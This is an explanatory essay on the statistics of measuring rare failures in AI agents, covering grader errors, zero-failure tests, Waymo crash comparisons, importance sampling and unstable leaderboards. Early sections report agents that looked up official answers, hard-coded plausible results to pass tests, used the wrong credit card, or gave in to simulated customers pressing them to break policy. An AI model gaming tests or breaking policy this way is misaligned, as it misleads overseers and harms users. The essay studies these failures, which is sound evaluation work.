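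On some tests, most recorded failures are real. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 failed runs from five benchmarks and judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. One task was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. On two of the benchmarks, 21.7% of the verdicts were wrong, but none were wrong among the 24 runs from WorkArena, where the grader checks specific records in a database. In *ProbeAgent* (2026), 95.0% of 940 recorded failures were substantive and 3.1% came from the testing software. However, as the table shows, a grader that produces few false failures for weak agents can still be wrong about most of the failures it records for a strong agent.

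### Harm that doesn't change the score

A grader that checks only the final result can also miss serious failures. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and used language models to search some of the logs of the agents' actions. They found that some agents had used the wrong credit card to book a flight. If an agent leaked a user's card details but still completed the task, it would score +0.01 against a baseline of 99%, the same as any other success.

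The logs also showed that agents sometimes succeeded without earning it. In eight cases on a web-research benchmark, agents found the official answers online. On two scientific benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. One ready-made agent for an airline benchmark included test questions among its examples, which the researchers discovered only after paying for the runs.

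Kirgis and colleagues show that agents with similar scores can differ widely in how often they make such failures. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar success rates on the benchmark. But on 13 of the sound airline tasks in which the simulated customer presses the agent to break company policy, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

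### Reading the runs

The remedy is to read every recorded failure and a random sample of the successes. When agents are competent, there are few failures to read. In the example with 10 true and 10 false failures, they account for only 20 of the 1,000 logs. Ideally, reviewers should not know which agent produced a run, because they might excuse one agent's failures more readily than another's. If they correct an answer key, they should regrade every agent with the corrected key.

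Reviewers also need to read the sample of successes, because reading only the failures can raise scores but never lower them. Suppose they read 98 of the 980 recorded successes and find one harmful act that the grader missed. The best estimate is then about ten such acts among the 980, as many as the true failures the grader caught. An estimate based on one case is very uncertain, but it is a good reason to read more of the successes.

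Language models can search the logs of the remaining successes. Kirgis and colleagues recommend giving them precise criteria and checking their labels against human judgments on logs that weren't used to write the criteria. These models can make grading mistakes too, but Kirgis and colleagues argue that recognizing a specific behavior in a log is much easier than carrying out the task. For rare and serious acts, such as deleting a database, they advise designing the search to miss as few cases as possible, because people can easily check the few runs it flags.

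## How many trials rare failures demand

Even with a correct baseline and a perfect grader, an evaluator can learn about rare failures only by running enough trials for some to occur. An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of passing every task in a 100-task test. A perfect agent would get the same score, so 100 tasks are usually too few to distinguish the two.

### Tests that allow no failures

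If an agent has failure rate q and its trials are independent, its chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − q)^n. A zero-failure test works backwards from this formula. The evaluator chooses the highest failure rate they are willing to accept, then makes n large enough that an agent with that rate would rarely pass. For a 5% chance of passing,

(1 − q)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − q) = −3.00. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so nq is about 3 and

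q ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n trials without a failure, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 such trials, the limit is about 1%, because an agent with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 300. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials for 95% confidence | Trials for 99% confidence |
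|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

A test at lower confidence needs fewer trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies agents trained by trial and error, needs only about 45 runs without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 5% at 90% confidence.

Many safety tests include too few trials to support the claims people want to base on them. AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that refuses them all could still comply with about one in 174 such requests. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that tests of this size are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

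Kaur's analysis also shows that a single failure can be reassuring. If a model's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, seeing no failures on 520 prompts favors the lower rate by about 14 to 1. One failure still favors it by about 7 to 1, because a model with a 1% rate would fail about five times on average. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, no failures favors the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1, and one failure favors the higher rate by 1.5 to 1.

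Good agents often fail a zero-failure test. An agent that fails one task in 2,000 is twice as reliable as the 4,603-trial test requires, but it passes only 10% of the time. To pass 90% of the time, an agent would have to fail no more than about one task in 44,000.

The formula also holds only if the trials are independent and resemble actual use. If the tasks come in groups of ten that the agent passes or fails together, 3,000 trials without a failure provide only as much evidence as 300 independent ones, and the evaluator can rule out a failure rate of 1% but not 0.1%. Similarly, running the same 30 tasks 100 times each reveals little about any other task.

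### What to do after a failure

Littlewood and Wright (1997) describe a real use of the 4,603-trial test in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*. The software had to shut down a nuclear reactor whenever its sensors indicated danger, and the design allowed it to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The utility company offered to show that the software met this limit by running about 5,000 simulated demands without a failure.

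If the software fails during such a test, the engineers have to fix the fault and test again. The simplest rule is to repeat the original test, but that ignores the evidence from the failure. Software that fails on exactly one demand in 1,000 has a 1% chance of passing each time, so it has an even chance of passing at least once in 69 attempts.

Littlewood and Wright first consider a rule that counts all the demands from every test. They start by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then update that belief after each result. To reach 99% confidence, the software must complete 4,602 demands without a failure, or 6,635 in total if one fails and 8,402 if two fail. (These totals are one lower than the standard formula gives.) If the first failure comes on demand 1,000, the software needs 5,635 more successes, compared with 2,033 if it comes on demand 4,602, so a late failure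 makes the next test shorter than the original.

They prefer a rule based on what the software will do next. Being 99% sure that the failure rate is below 0.1% leaves a 1% chance that it is higher, with no limit on how much higher. With the same starting belief, the chance that the next m demands all succeed after n successes and no failures is

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

Software that has just completed 4,602 demands without failure has an 82% chance of completing the next 1,000 without failure. Under this rule, a failure always makes the next test longer. After one failure, the two tests must total 9,681 demands to get back to 82%, so even if the failure came at the very end of the first test, the second would have to last another 5,079 demands.

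Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that neither rule accounts for the possibility that a repair introduces a new fault. This gap is serious for AI agents because retraining a model to remove one failure can change how it handles tasks it used to pass.

### One failure in a billion hours

Some systems need failure rates so low that no practical test can confirm them. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement for civil aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, a test to confirm that rate would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

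Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, a single copy would run for 1.1 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running together would take 114 years to produce the first failure.

Even if engineers fix faults as they appear, reaching a very low failure rate can take impractically long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement from such fixes using data from six programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed bugs. But the trend implied that they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

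The limit depends on how quickly a test can reproduce the system's use. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received one input a month and a test took a tenth of a second per input, the expected test time would be only 16 days. Evaluators can run many copies of an AI agent in simulation, but at ten cents a run, a zero-failure test for a failure rate of one in a million would cost about $300,000.

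Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion. For someone who starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for t₀ hours without a failure, the chance that it runs another t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000, so for an even chance of a billion more, the system must first run for a billion hours without a failure.

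Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say they never meant to set a fixed numerical limit. Faster computers allow much longer simulated tests, but the main doubt then becomes whether the simulation and the grader are correct. If a grader catches half of an agent's failures, a test with no recorded failures has to be twice as long to support the same claim. If it wrongly fails 1% of successes, even a perfect agent has only a 5% chance of passing a 299-trial test.

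AI agents may need very low failure rates too, because so many people use them. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if more than a billion people run agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times.

### Comparing two agents

Showing that one agent fails less often than another takes more trials than showing that a single agent's failure rate is below some limit. Suppose the agents have failure rates q₁ and q₂, and each attempts its own random sample of n tasks. The number of runs each agent needs is about

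n = 7.85 × [q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂)] / (q₁ − q₂)²

The number 7.85 is the square of about 2.8. The true gap between the agents must be about 2.8 standard errors, made up of 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 for 80% power. The evaluator then has a 5% chance of reporting a difference between two equal agents and an 80% chance of detecting the true gap.

| Failure rates | Runs for each agent | Expected failures |
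|---|---|---|
| 50% and 25% | 55 | 27 and 14 |
| 10% and 5% | 430 | 43 and 22 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 | 46 and 23 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 23,500 | 47 and 24 |
| 51% and 50% | 39,000 | 19,900 and 19,500 |

When failures are rare, detecting that one agent fails half as often as another takes a combined total of about 70 failures. If both agents' failure rates fall tenfold, the test therefore needs about ten times as many runs.

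The last row shows that high success rates can also make a comparison easier. Detecting a gap of one percentage point takes 39,000 runs when the agents succeed 49% and 50% of the time, but only 2,300 when they succeed 98% and 99% of the time, because results vary less by chance when an agent nearly always succeeds. Both gaps amount to one fewer failure per 100 tasks, so an evaluator who cares about the number of failures needs fewer runs to compare strong agents. The comparison gets harder only when the evaluator wants to detect the same proportional improvement at ever lower failure rates.

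### Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo has one of the largest real comparisons of this kind, which sets its robotaxis' crash rate against that of human drivers on similar roads in the same areas. Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026. They had been in 94% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death than human drivers would have been, or 47 fewer crashes.

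A later update from Waymo covers 271.3 million miles to the end of June and gives a reduction of 95%, or 55 crashes. These figures imply that Waymo's cars had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, even with a count as small as three. If the human rate is exactly right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%.

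The exact percentage is still sensitive to individual crashes. Waymo doesn't count a crash as serious until it obtains the police report, so the total could rise. Two more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, was the first to find a statistically significant reduction in serious injuries. Waymo says it still hasn't driven enough miles to report a separate result for deaths.

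Results for single cities can be much weaker. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had driven 5.4 million miles by March without a serious-injury crash, but human drivers would have had only about 1.2 such crashes over the same distance. A fleet that crashed at the human rate would have a 30% chance of having none. By June, the cars had driven 8.6 million miles, still without one, and that chance had fallen to about 15%. By the rule of three, showing that their rate is below the human one would take about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash.

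Waymo can already show a clear improvement in Atlanta for milder crashes, because they are more common. By June, its cars there had 92% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed and 87% fewer that injured anyone. Counting milder failures is a common way to shorten a test, but it supports a claim about severe failures only if their rate falls along with the rate of milder ones.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample there was small.

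Waymo itself reports a 90% reduction in crashes with injuries in San Francisco. The two results cover different crashes and periods. Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most, so the choice of baseline may explain part of the gap.

IIHS criticizes the federal reporting system for requiring companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive. The researchers could therefore calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. They also had to judge which crashes a person would have reported, and kept 22% of the 736 they reviewed.

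Critics also object to Waymo's comparison because the human rate includes drunk and tired drivers and people in old cars. Waymo replies that nobody has reliable data on the miles driven by sober drivers. It also points to a study with the insurer Swiss Re, in which Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models. Critics add that a robotaxi sometimes has nobody inside to injure. But airbag deployments don't depend on passengers, and crashes with a deployment fell by 82%, as much as crashes with injuries did.

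Waymo also combines miles from many software versions, because separating them by version would leave too few crashes to compare. A recent change in the crash rate may therefore not show in the total. The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles.

### Running both agents on the same tasks

Most evaluators can't collect hundreds of millions of trials, but they can often get more information from each one. When two agents attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can use McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks that one agent passes and the other fails. If the agents are equally good, each should pass about half of these tasks. If the same agent passes all of them, six tasks are enough for a significant result (p = 0.03), while five give only p = 0.06.

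Suppose one agent fails 2% of tasks and another fails 1%, and the better agent fails only tasks that the worse one also fails. Testing both agents on the same set of about 790 tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing them on separate sets would take 2,300 tasks per agent to give the same chance. If the two agents' failures are unrelated, using the same tasks barely reduces the number needed.

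A paired test reduces the number of trials needed by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the agents' results. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of language models and found that, at the median, the unpaired formula required 2.15 times as many questions as the paired test. The evaluator can also replay the same faults in each run being compared, as *ANI-Gamut* (2026) does when it tests agents through different network interfaces.

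Even with pairing, a very small test can detect only large differences. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents respect limits on what they may do, compares results on 45 paired scenarios. A difference is significant only if at least six scenarios change in the same direction, so it must be at least 13 percentage points.

### Looking for failures deliberately

Another approach is to test an agent in the situations where it is most likely to fail. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, did this with agents that controlled a simulated car or human body. They trained a model to predict failures, using the mistakes weaker agents had made earlier in training, then tested the finished agents in the situations the model rated most dangerous.

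The body-control agent, which was supposed to stay standing, fell about once in 110,000 random trials. The search found a fall after about 33 trials, roughly 3,100 times faster. For the car, it found crashes 198 times faster than random trials did.

Finding failures quickly doesn't reveal how often they happen in normal use. To estimate that, the evaluator has to weight each result by how common its situation is in normal use relative to the test. This method is called importance sampling, and the estimate is

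q ≈ (1/n) Σ cᵢ P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

Here cᵢ is 1 if trial i fails and 0 if it succeeds, P(xᵢ) is the probability of the trial's situation in normal use, and Q(xᵢ) is the probability of that situation in the test.

Suppose 1% of situations are hard, and the agent fails 10% of those and none of the rest. Its overall failure rate is 0.1%, so an evaluator who runs 1,000 ordinary trials would expect one failure. If half of the 1,000 trials use hard situations instead, the expected number of failures rises to 50, each with a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. The 50 weights add up to 1, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of 0.1%. The evaluator would need about 53,000 ordinary trials to get an equally precise estimate.

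The method becomes unreliable if the evaluator is wrong about where the failures are. Suppose the agent also fails in 0.1% of ordinary situations, which doubles its overall failure rate to about 0.2%. The 500 ordinary trials have a 61% chance of containing none of these failures, in which case the estimate would be about half the true rate. If one did appear, it would count 99 times as much as a failure in a hard situation. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* warns that such heavy weights can make the estimate collapse.

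Uesato and colleagues reduced the number of trials less when they estimated failure rates than when they only looked for failures. To get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, they needed 14 times fewer trials for the car and 34 times fewer for the body-control agent. They also compared 50 versions of the body-control agent. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them and so could not rank those 36, while the guided tests quickly exposed the weaker ones. The approach assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to how the agent under test fails.

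In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied a related method to language models answering simple math problems with varying names and numbers. The failures were highly concentrated. In one juggling problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. By sampling such cases more often, they reduced the number of model runs by a factor of up to 156. They found that models with more than 99.9% accuracy could still differ in failure rate by a factor of 2.4.

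Kim and colleagues' method needs some failures to learn from, and they left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few. The reduction in runs also depends on how concentrated the failures are. When they took a majority vote over 16 answers, which filters out random mistakes, one model needed 16 times fewer runs. With a vote over four answers, the reduction was less than fourfold.

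Other methods change how the model generates its answers. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) notes that an event with a probability of one in 100,000 may need about a million ordinary samples. Its method shifts sampling towards promising partial answers while the model is still writing them.

A deliberate search for failures can also give evidence that an agent is safe, but only if it is more likely to succeed on unsafe agents than on safe ones. Kaur gives the example of an attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the attack fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. An ordinary test would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to shift the odds as much, if unsafe models cause harm on 0.1% of prompts and safe ones on 0.05%. If the attack succeeds against 90% of both safe and unsafe models,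 its failure is not evidence either way.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A request that gets a harmful answer once in 200 attempts will usually look safe if the evaluator tries it only once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability of a harmful answer for each request in a test, then use the ten highest probabilities to predict how likely the worst request in a much larger set is to get one.

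Suppose one request in n has a chance greater than p of getting a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues assume that −ln(−ln p) rises linearly with ln n, so ln p shrinks toward zero by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, if the worst of 100 requests has a 0.1% chance of a harmful answer and the worst of 1,000 has a 1% chance, ln p has shrunk by a third, from −6.9 to −4.6. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 will have a chance of about 4.6%, and the worst of 100,000 about 13%.

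Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A forecast within a factor of ten is precise enough for a warning but not for ranking similar agents, since a forecast of 1% could mean a true probability anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.

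The method assumes that future requests resemble the test requests and that the pattern continues beyond the data. Jones and colleagues didn't test how it performs when the kind of request changes. An attacker who adapts to the model would break the first assumption.

### Using earlier evidence

Earlier evidence can also shorten the test. If a previous version of an agent completed 3,000 trials without a failure, and the evaluator is certain the update changed nothing relevant, the new version needs only 1,603 more to reach the 4,603 in the table. If the update might have made the agent worse, the earlier trials count for less, and possibly for nothing.

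A developer's record with other products usually adds little evidence that a new one is reliable. Suppose a method of building software has produced a sufficiently reliable system n times out of n. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone with no other information should give the next system a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of being reliable enough. Ten successes out of ten give about 92%, far short of what an aircraft requires. They also show that someone who wants to conclude from a 1,000-hour test that the median time to failure is a million hours essentially has to believe it before the test begins.

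### Stopping early

A test of fixed length can continue long after the result is clear. The poker program Libratus played 120,000 hands against professionals over 20 days because the organizers had set that number in advance. An evaluator can't safely stop as soon as an ordinary confidence interval looks good, because each check adds another chance of mistaking luck for a real result. In *AV-AIVAT*, Li and colleagues use confidence sequences, which are intervals designed to remain valid however often the evaluator checks them.

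Correcting poker results for luck with AIVAT reduced the number of hands needed to estimate an agent's average winnings, but the size of the reduction depended on the statistical method. With an approximate confidence sequence, whose width is based on the variation observed so far, raw results took a median of 74 times as many hands as corrected ones to estimate the average to within one big blind per hand. With an exact method, which gives a guarantee for any number of hands, raw results took only 1.37 times as many.

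The exact method gains so little because it has to allow for the largest possible loss, even if no such loss has occurred. If a hand can win or lose at most B, the margin of error after t hands is at least

4B ln(2/α)/t

where α is the permitted chance of error. With stacks of 200 big blinds and α = 0.05, a margin of one big blind takes at least 2,951 hands, even if every hand gives the same result. A margin of half a big blind takes at least 5,902, which is more than any agent in the study played. The approximate method reached that margin after a median of 56.5 corrected hands.

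Even the factor of 1.37 isn't fully guaranteed. A player can't lose more than 200 big blinds in a hand, but AIVAT's corrections can push a score beyond that limit. For Leduc hold'em, a much smaller poker game, Li and colleagues proved that corrected scores stay within 117 chips, compared with 13 for raw results. Reducing the typical variation can therefore increase the largest possible loss that the exact method must allow for.

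The approximate method has the opposite weakness. When Li and colleagues checked it by resampling the hands, it gave false positives on corrected scores 12.4% of the time instead of the intended 5%. It can also miss a rare blunder. Suppose an agent blunders once in every 100 hands on average, losing its whole stack of 200 big blinds each time, and the evaluator doesn't know the agent's strategy. These blunders lose the agent an average of two big blinds per hand, but a test of 56 hands has a 57% chance of not containing one. If the test contains none, the evaluator could stop with a reported margin of half a big blind and an estimate about two big blinds too high.

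## Why rankings of strong agents are unstable

Suppose two agents each attempt 200 tasks. One fails on 0.5% of tasks and the other on 1%, so on average the first fails once and the second twice. The better agent finishes ahead 61% of the time, the two tie 21% of the time, and the worse agent finishes ahead 18% of the time. If the evaluator repeats the test with fresh tasks, the two tests have a 22% chance of ranking the agents in opposite orders. With 1,000 tasks each, the better agent would finish ahead 88% of the time.

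The best agent comes first less often on a longer leaderboard, because each extra competitor might get a low failure count by luck. In the table below, one agent fails 0.5% of the time and its nine competitors each fail 1% of the time.

| Tasks per agent | Best agent alone in first place | Best agent tied for first | At least one worse agent ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 14% | 33% |
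| 5,000 | 98% | under 1% | 1% |

The leader's score is misleading too. On 200 tasks, there is an 83% chance that at least one of the ten agents gets a perfect score, even though every agent sometimes fails.

### Elo ratings

After every game, a player's Elo rating changes in proportion to the residual. For a player rated R against an opponent rated Rₒ, the expected score is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rₒ − R)/400))

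where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. The rating then changes by K(S − E), where S is the actual score and K is a constant that limits how far one game can move the rating. A player rated about 800 points above the opponent has an expected score of 99%. With K = 32, this favorite gains 0.32 points for a win and loses 31.68 for a defeat, so one defeat cancels 99 wins.

Kolasani and colleagues rate a language model by finding the rating at which its total expected score equals its total actual score. The precision of that estimate depends on the sum of E(1 − E) over all games, where E is the model's expected score in a game. Each game adds 0.25 to the sum if the players are equal but only 0.0099 if one is a 99% favorite, so the lopsided game provides about 1/25 as much information. Over 100 games, the 95% margin of error is about 68 points for equal players and 342 when one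 is a 99% favorite.

A favorite who wins 99 of 100 games gets an Elo rating 798 points above the opponent's. Winning 98 instead would reduce the gap to 676, while winning 49 games instead of 50 in an even match would change it by only 7 points. If the favorite wins all 100, no finite rating gap fits the result. Ignoring draws, a player with a 99% chance of winning each game has a 37% chance of winning all 100.

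The usual remedy is to find stronger opponents. In *LLM Chess*, o3 at medium reasoning won all 30 of its games against the opponent that moved at random, so Kolasani and colleagues tested some of the better models against Dragon 1, a chess engine with adjustable skill. The engine's weakest setting is rated about 250, and each step up adds 125 points. They estimated o3's rating at low reasoning as 758. By the Elo formula, a model with that rating should score 95% against the weakest setting and 51% against the fifth, so a game at the fifth setting provides about five times as much information about the model's rating as a game at the weakest.

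### Chess openings that favor one side

The best chess engines have no stronger opponents to play, and they almost always draw with each other. Pohl, who compiles openings for engine tests, ran 1,000 games between Stockfish 16 and Torch 1 from balanced positions. Stockfish won 64, lost 20 and drew 916, which amounts to a rating gap of 15 points.

Engine competitions therefore start from positions that favor one side. The two engines play each position twice, swapping colors, and the two games are scored as a pair. If the favored side wins both games, the pair is tied and doesn't help determine which engine is stronger. If one engine wins with the advantage and draws without it, it wins the pair 1½ to ½. The chess programmer who posts as cosmobobak explains that organizers look for positions where the favored side is about equally likely to win or draw, which usually means an advantage of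 about one pawn.

The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) follows the same principle when it chooses openings for some of its leagues. It aims to keep draws below 80% while limiting the number of pairs in which the same color wins both games. According to Chessdom, openings that the engine Leela rates below +0.30 are almost certain to end in a draw in the final.

An opening can also be too unbalanced. In *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*, a discussion on Stockfish's development site, a user describes a match between two copies of one engine, with one allowed to search twice as many positions per move. Over 1,000 games, the copy with the larger search won 416, drew 462 and lost 122. The user concluded that about a quarter of the openings were so lopsided that even this copy couldn't win the pair of games played from each.

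Using harder starting positions, such as unbalanced openings, changes the rating gaps between chess engines. In a forum thread, *Unbalanced Human Openings V2.00 released* (2021), the chess programmer Larry Kaufman warns that if some testers use unbalanced openings and others use normal ones, rating gaps will depend mostly on how many games come from each group. A new top engine would rate much higher on a list with more unbalanced games.

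Evaluators can separate the leading AI agents with fewer trials by picking tasks that those agents fail about half the time, but this ranks the agents only on those tasks. A company that wants an agent for routine refunds needs to know which one fails least often on refunds, and that may not be the agent that solves the most hard problems.

### Overlapping ranks in poker

Published rankings often separate agents by less than the margin of error. The table shows the top five language models in the GTO Wizard Benchmark's 5,000-hand matches, with results in big blinds per 100 hands. Provost and colleagues call their error figures the standard deviation of the match, interpreted here as the standard error of each model's average.

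| Place | Model | Result | Standard error | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.3 (extra high reasoning) | −16.0 | 3.0 | 1 to 6 |
| 2 | GPT-5.4 (extra high reasoning) | −17.8 | 3.7 | 1 to 7 |
| 3 | GPT-5.3 (high reasoning) | −18.2 | 3.9 | 1 to 7 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 8.6 | 1 to 9 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 | 10.1 | 1 to 9 |

The last column comes from comparing each model with the other 13 in the study. One model counts as clearly above another if the gap between them is more than 1.96 times the gap's standard error, which is the square root of the sum of the two models' squared standard errors. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models clearly above it, and its worst possible rank is 14 minus the number clearly below it. All five models have a best possible rank of first.

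Part of the uncertainty arises because some agents' results are less precise than others. To match the precision of GPT-5.3's result, Opus 4.5 would have to play about 11 times as many hands, which would cost about $1,600 at the same price per hand as its first 5,000.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Li and colleagues simulated a leaderboard with 2,000 entries to measure how often repeated checking creates a false difference. They took the 71,439 luck-corrected poker results from their study and shifted them so the true average was zero. Each entry drew at most 5,000 of these results at random. From the 30th hand on, the simulated evaluator calculated an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every hand and stopped as soon as the interval excluded zero.

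With this procedure, 1,227 entries (61%) appeared to have an effect, although none did. Half of these false positives occurred within 59 hands. Li and colleagues then recalculated the intervals at the same stopping points using an approximate confidence sequence, which allows for repeated checking, and only one false positive remained.

When the approximate method was used to monitor all 5,000 hands, it still showed a false effect for 10.4% of entries. It also needs more hands to confirm a real effect. When Li and colleagues added a true advantage of 0.1 big blinds per hand, the ordinary interval showed an effect for 97% of entries, but the approximate method confirmed only 1.4% of those results at the point where the evaluator had stopped. When play continued, the approximate method detected the advantage in 81% of entries, after a median of about 960 hands.

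Submitting the same agent several times and keeping its best score has a similar effect. In the opening example, suppose the developer of the agent with the 1% failure rate submits it five times, each time on new tasks, while the better agent has one attempt. The worse agent then finishes ahead 44% of the time instead of 18%. A leaderboard should therefore show how many times each developer submitted an agent, as well as the rule for ending each test.

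### Surgeons with too few operations

England's National Health Service began publishing death rates for individual surgeons in June 2013. A study by Kate Walker and colleagues in *The Lancet* found that a typical bowel cancer surgeon performed about 10 of these operations a year, and would need to perform ten times as many for death rates to identify even 60% of poor performers (London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, *Public reporting of death rates is unlikely to identify poorly performing surgeons*, 2013).

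With three years of data combined, about three-quarters of heart and hip-fracture surgeons had enough operations, but only 17% of bowel cancer surgeons did. With five years, about a third of bowel cancer surgeons did.

*Individual surgeon mortality rates* (Harrison, Drake and colleagues, 2016) repeated the exercise with the published tables. For colon cancer, the national death rate was 3%, and the median surgeon had 55 recorded operations. With that many operations, a surgeon whose patients died at three times the national rate would have only about a 20% chance of standing out. Raising that chance to 90% would take more than 200 operations.

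Harrison and colleagues doubt that even a whole career would include enough thyroid operations to identify a surgeon with five times the average death rate, which is 0.08%. Such a surgeon has a 76% chance of recording no deaths in 69 operations, the median number. Across the six procedures they studied, the tables rated all but one surgeon as acceptable.

Both studies warn against treating an unremarkable death rate as evidence of good performance. They recommend judging individual surgeons on more common outcomes, such as complications, and analyzing rare deaths by hospital. Evaluators of AI agents can often run more trials instead. If they can't, they could make similar compromises by reporting milder failures or pooling results from agents built on the same model.

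### Requiring every run to succeed

Some agent benchmarks report pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on a task in all of k independent runs. τ-bench, the customer-service simulation, introduced it to measure how consistently an agent succeeds. If each run succeeds with probability ρ, pass^k is ρ^k, which makes small failure rates look much larger.

| Failure rate per run | One run | All of 10 runs | All of 100 runs |
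|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.0% | 90.4% | 36.6% |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 95.1% | 60.6% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

The agents that fail 1% and 0.5% of the time differ by half a percentage point in their chance of succeeding on one run, but by 24 points in their chance of succeeding on all of 100 runs. The larger gap shows a user what the difference means in practice, but it doesn't make the ranking more certain. If all tasks are equally hard, estimated pass^k ranks agents in the same order as estimated success rate, and the calculation magnifies differences due to luck as well as differences in skill.

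Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, examine how to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds c times in N runs of a task, the unbiased estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure:

C(c, k)/C(N, k)

Here C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from c. An agent that succeeds in nine of ten runs has an estimated pass^5 of 126/252, or 50%, so one failure halves its score on that task. Raising the observed success rate to the fifth power would give 59%, but that method overestimates pass^5 on average.

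If the agent succeeds in all ten runs, its estimated success rate is 100% and the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. But its true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence.

pass^k does add information when failures are concentrated in certain tasks. Suppose one agent always fails the same 10% of tasks, while another has a 5% chance of failing any task. The second has the higher success rate, 95% against 90%, but its pass^8 is only 66%, while the first agent's is still 90%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general rule that such shared variation makes pass^k higher than the average success rate raised to the power k.

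Milletarì and Kundu compare a Qwen model before and after further training on business tasks. In banking support, its average success rate rose from 48% to 62%. Across all five business areas, its chance of solving a task at least once in 20 attempts hardly changed, so it mainly became more consistent on tasks it could already solve. Its observed success rate fell on 28 of the 104 banking tasks, even though the banking average rose.

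### Accuracy has improved faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether more capable models are also more reliable. They ran 15 models, released over 24 months, on 165 general-assistant tasks from the benchmark GAIA and 26 verified tasks from τ-bench. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded instructions, simulated faults in the tools and asked the models how confident they were.

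The consistency score for each task is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeed. An agent scores 1 if it passes all five runs or fails all five, 0.36 if it passes four, and 0.04 if it passes three. The overall reliability score combines consistency with robustness to changes and the quality of the confidence estimates.

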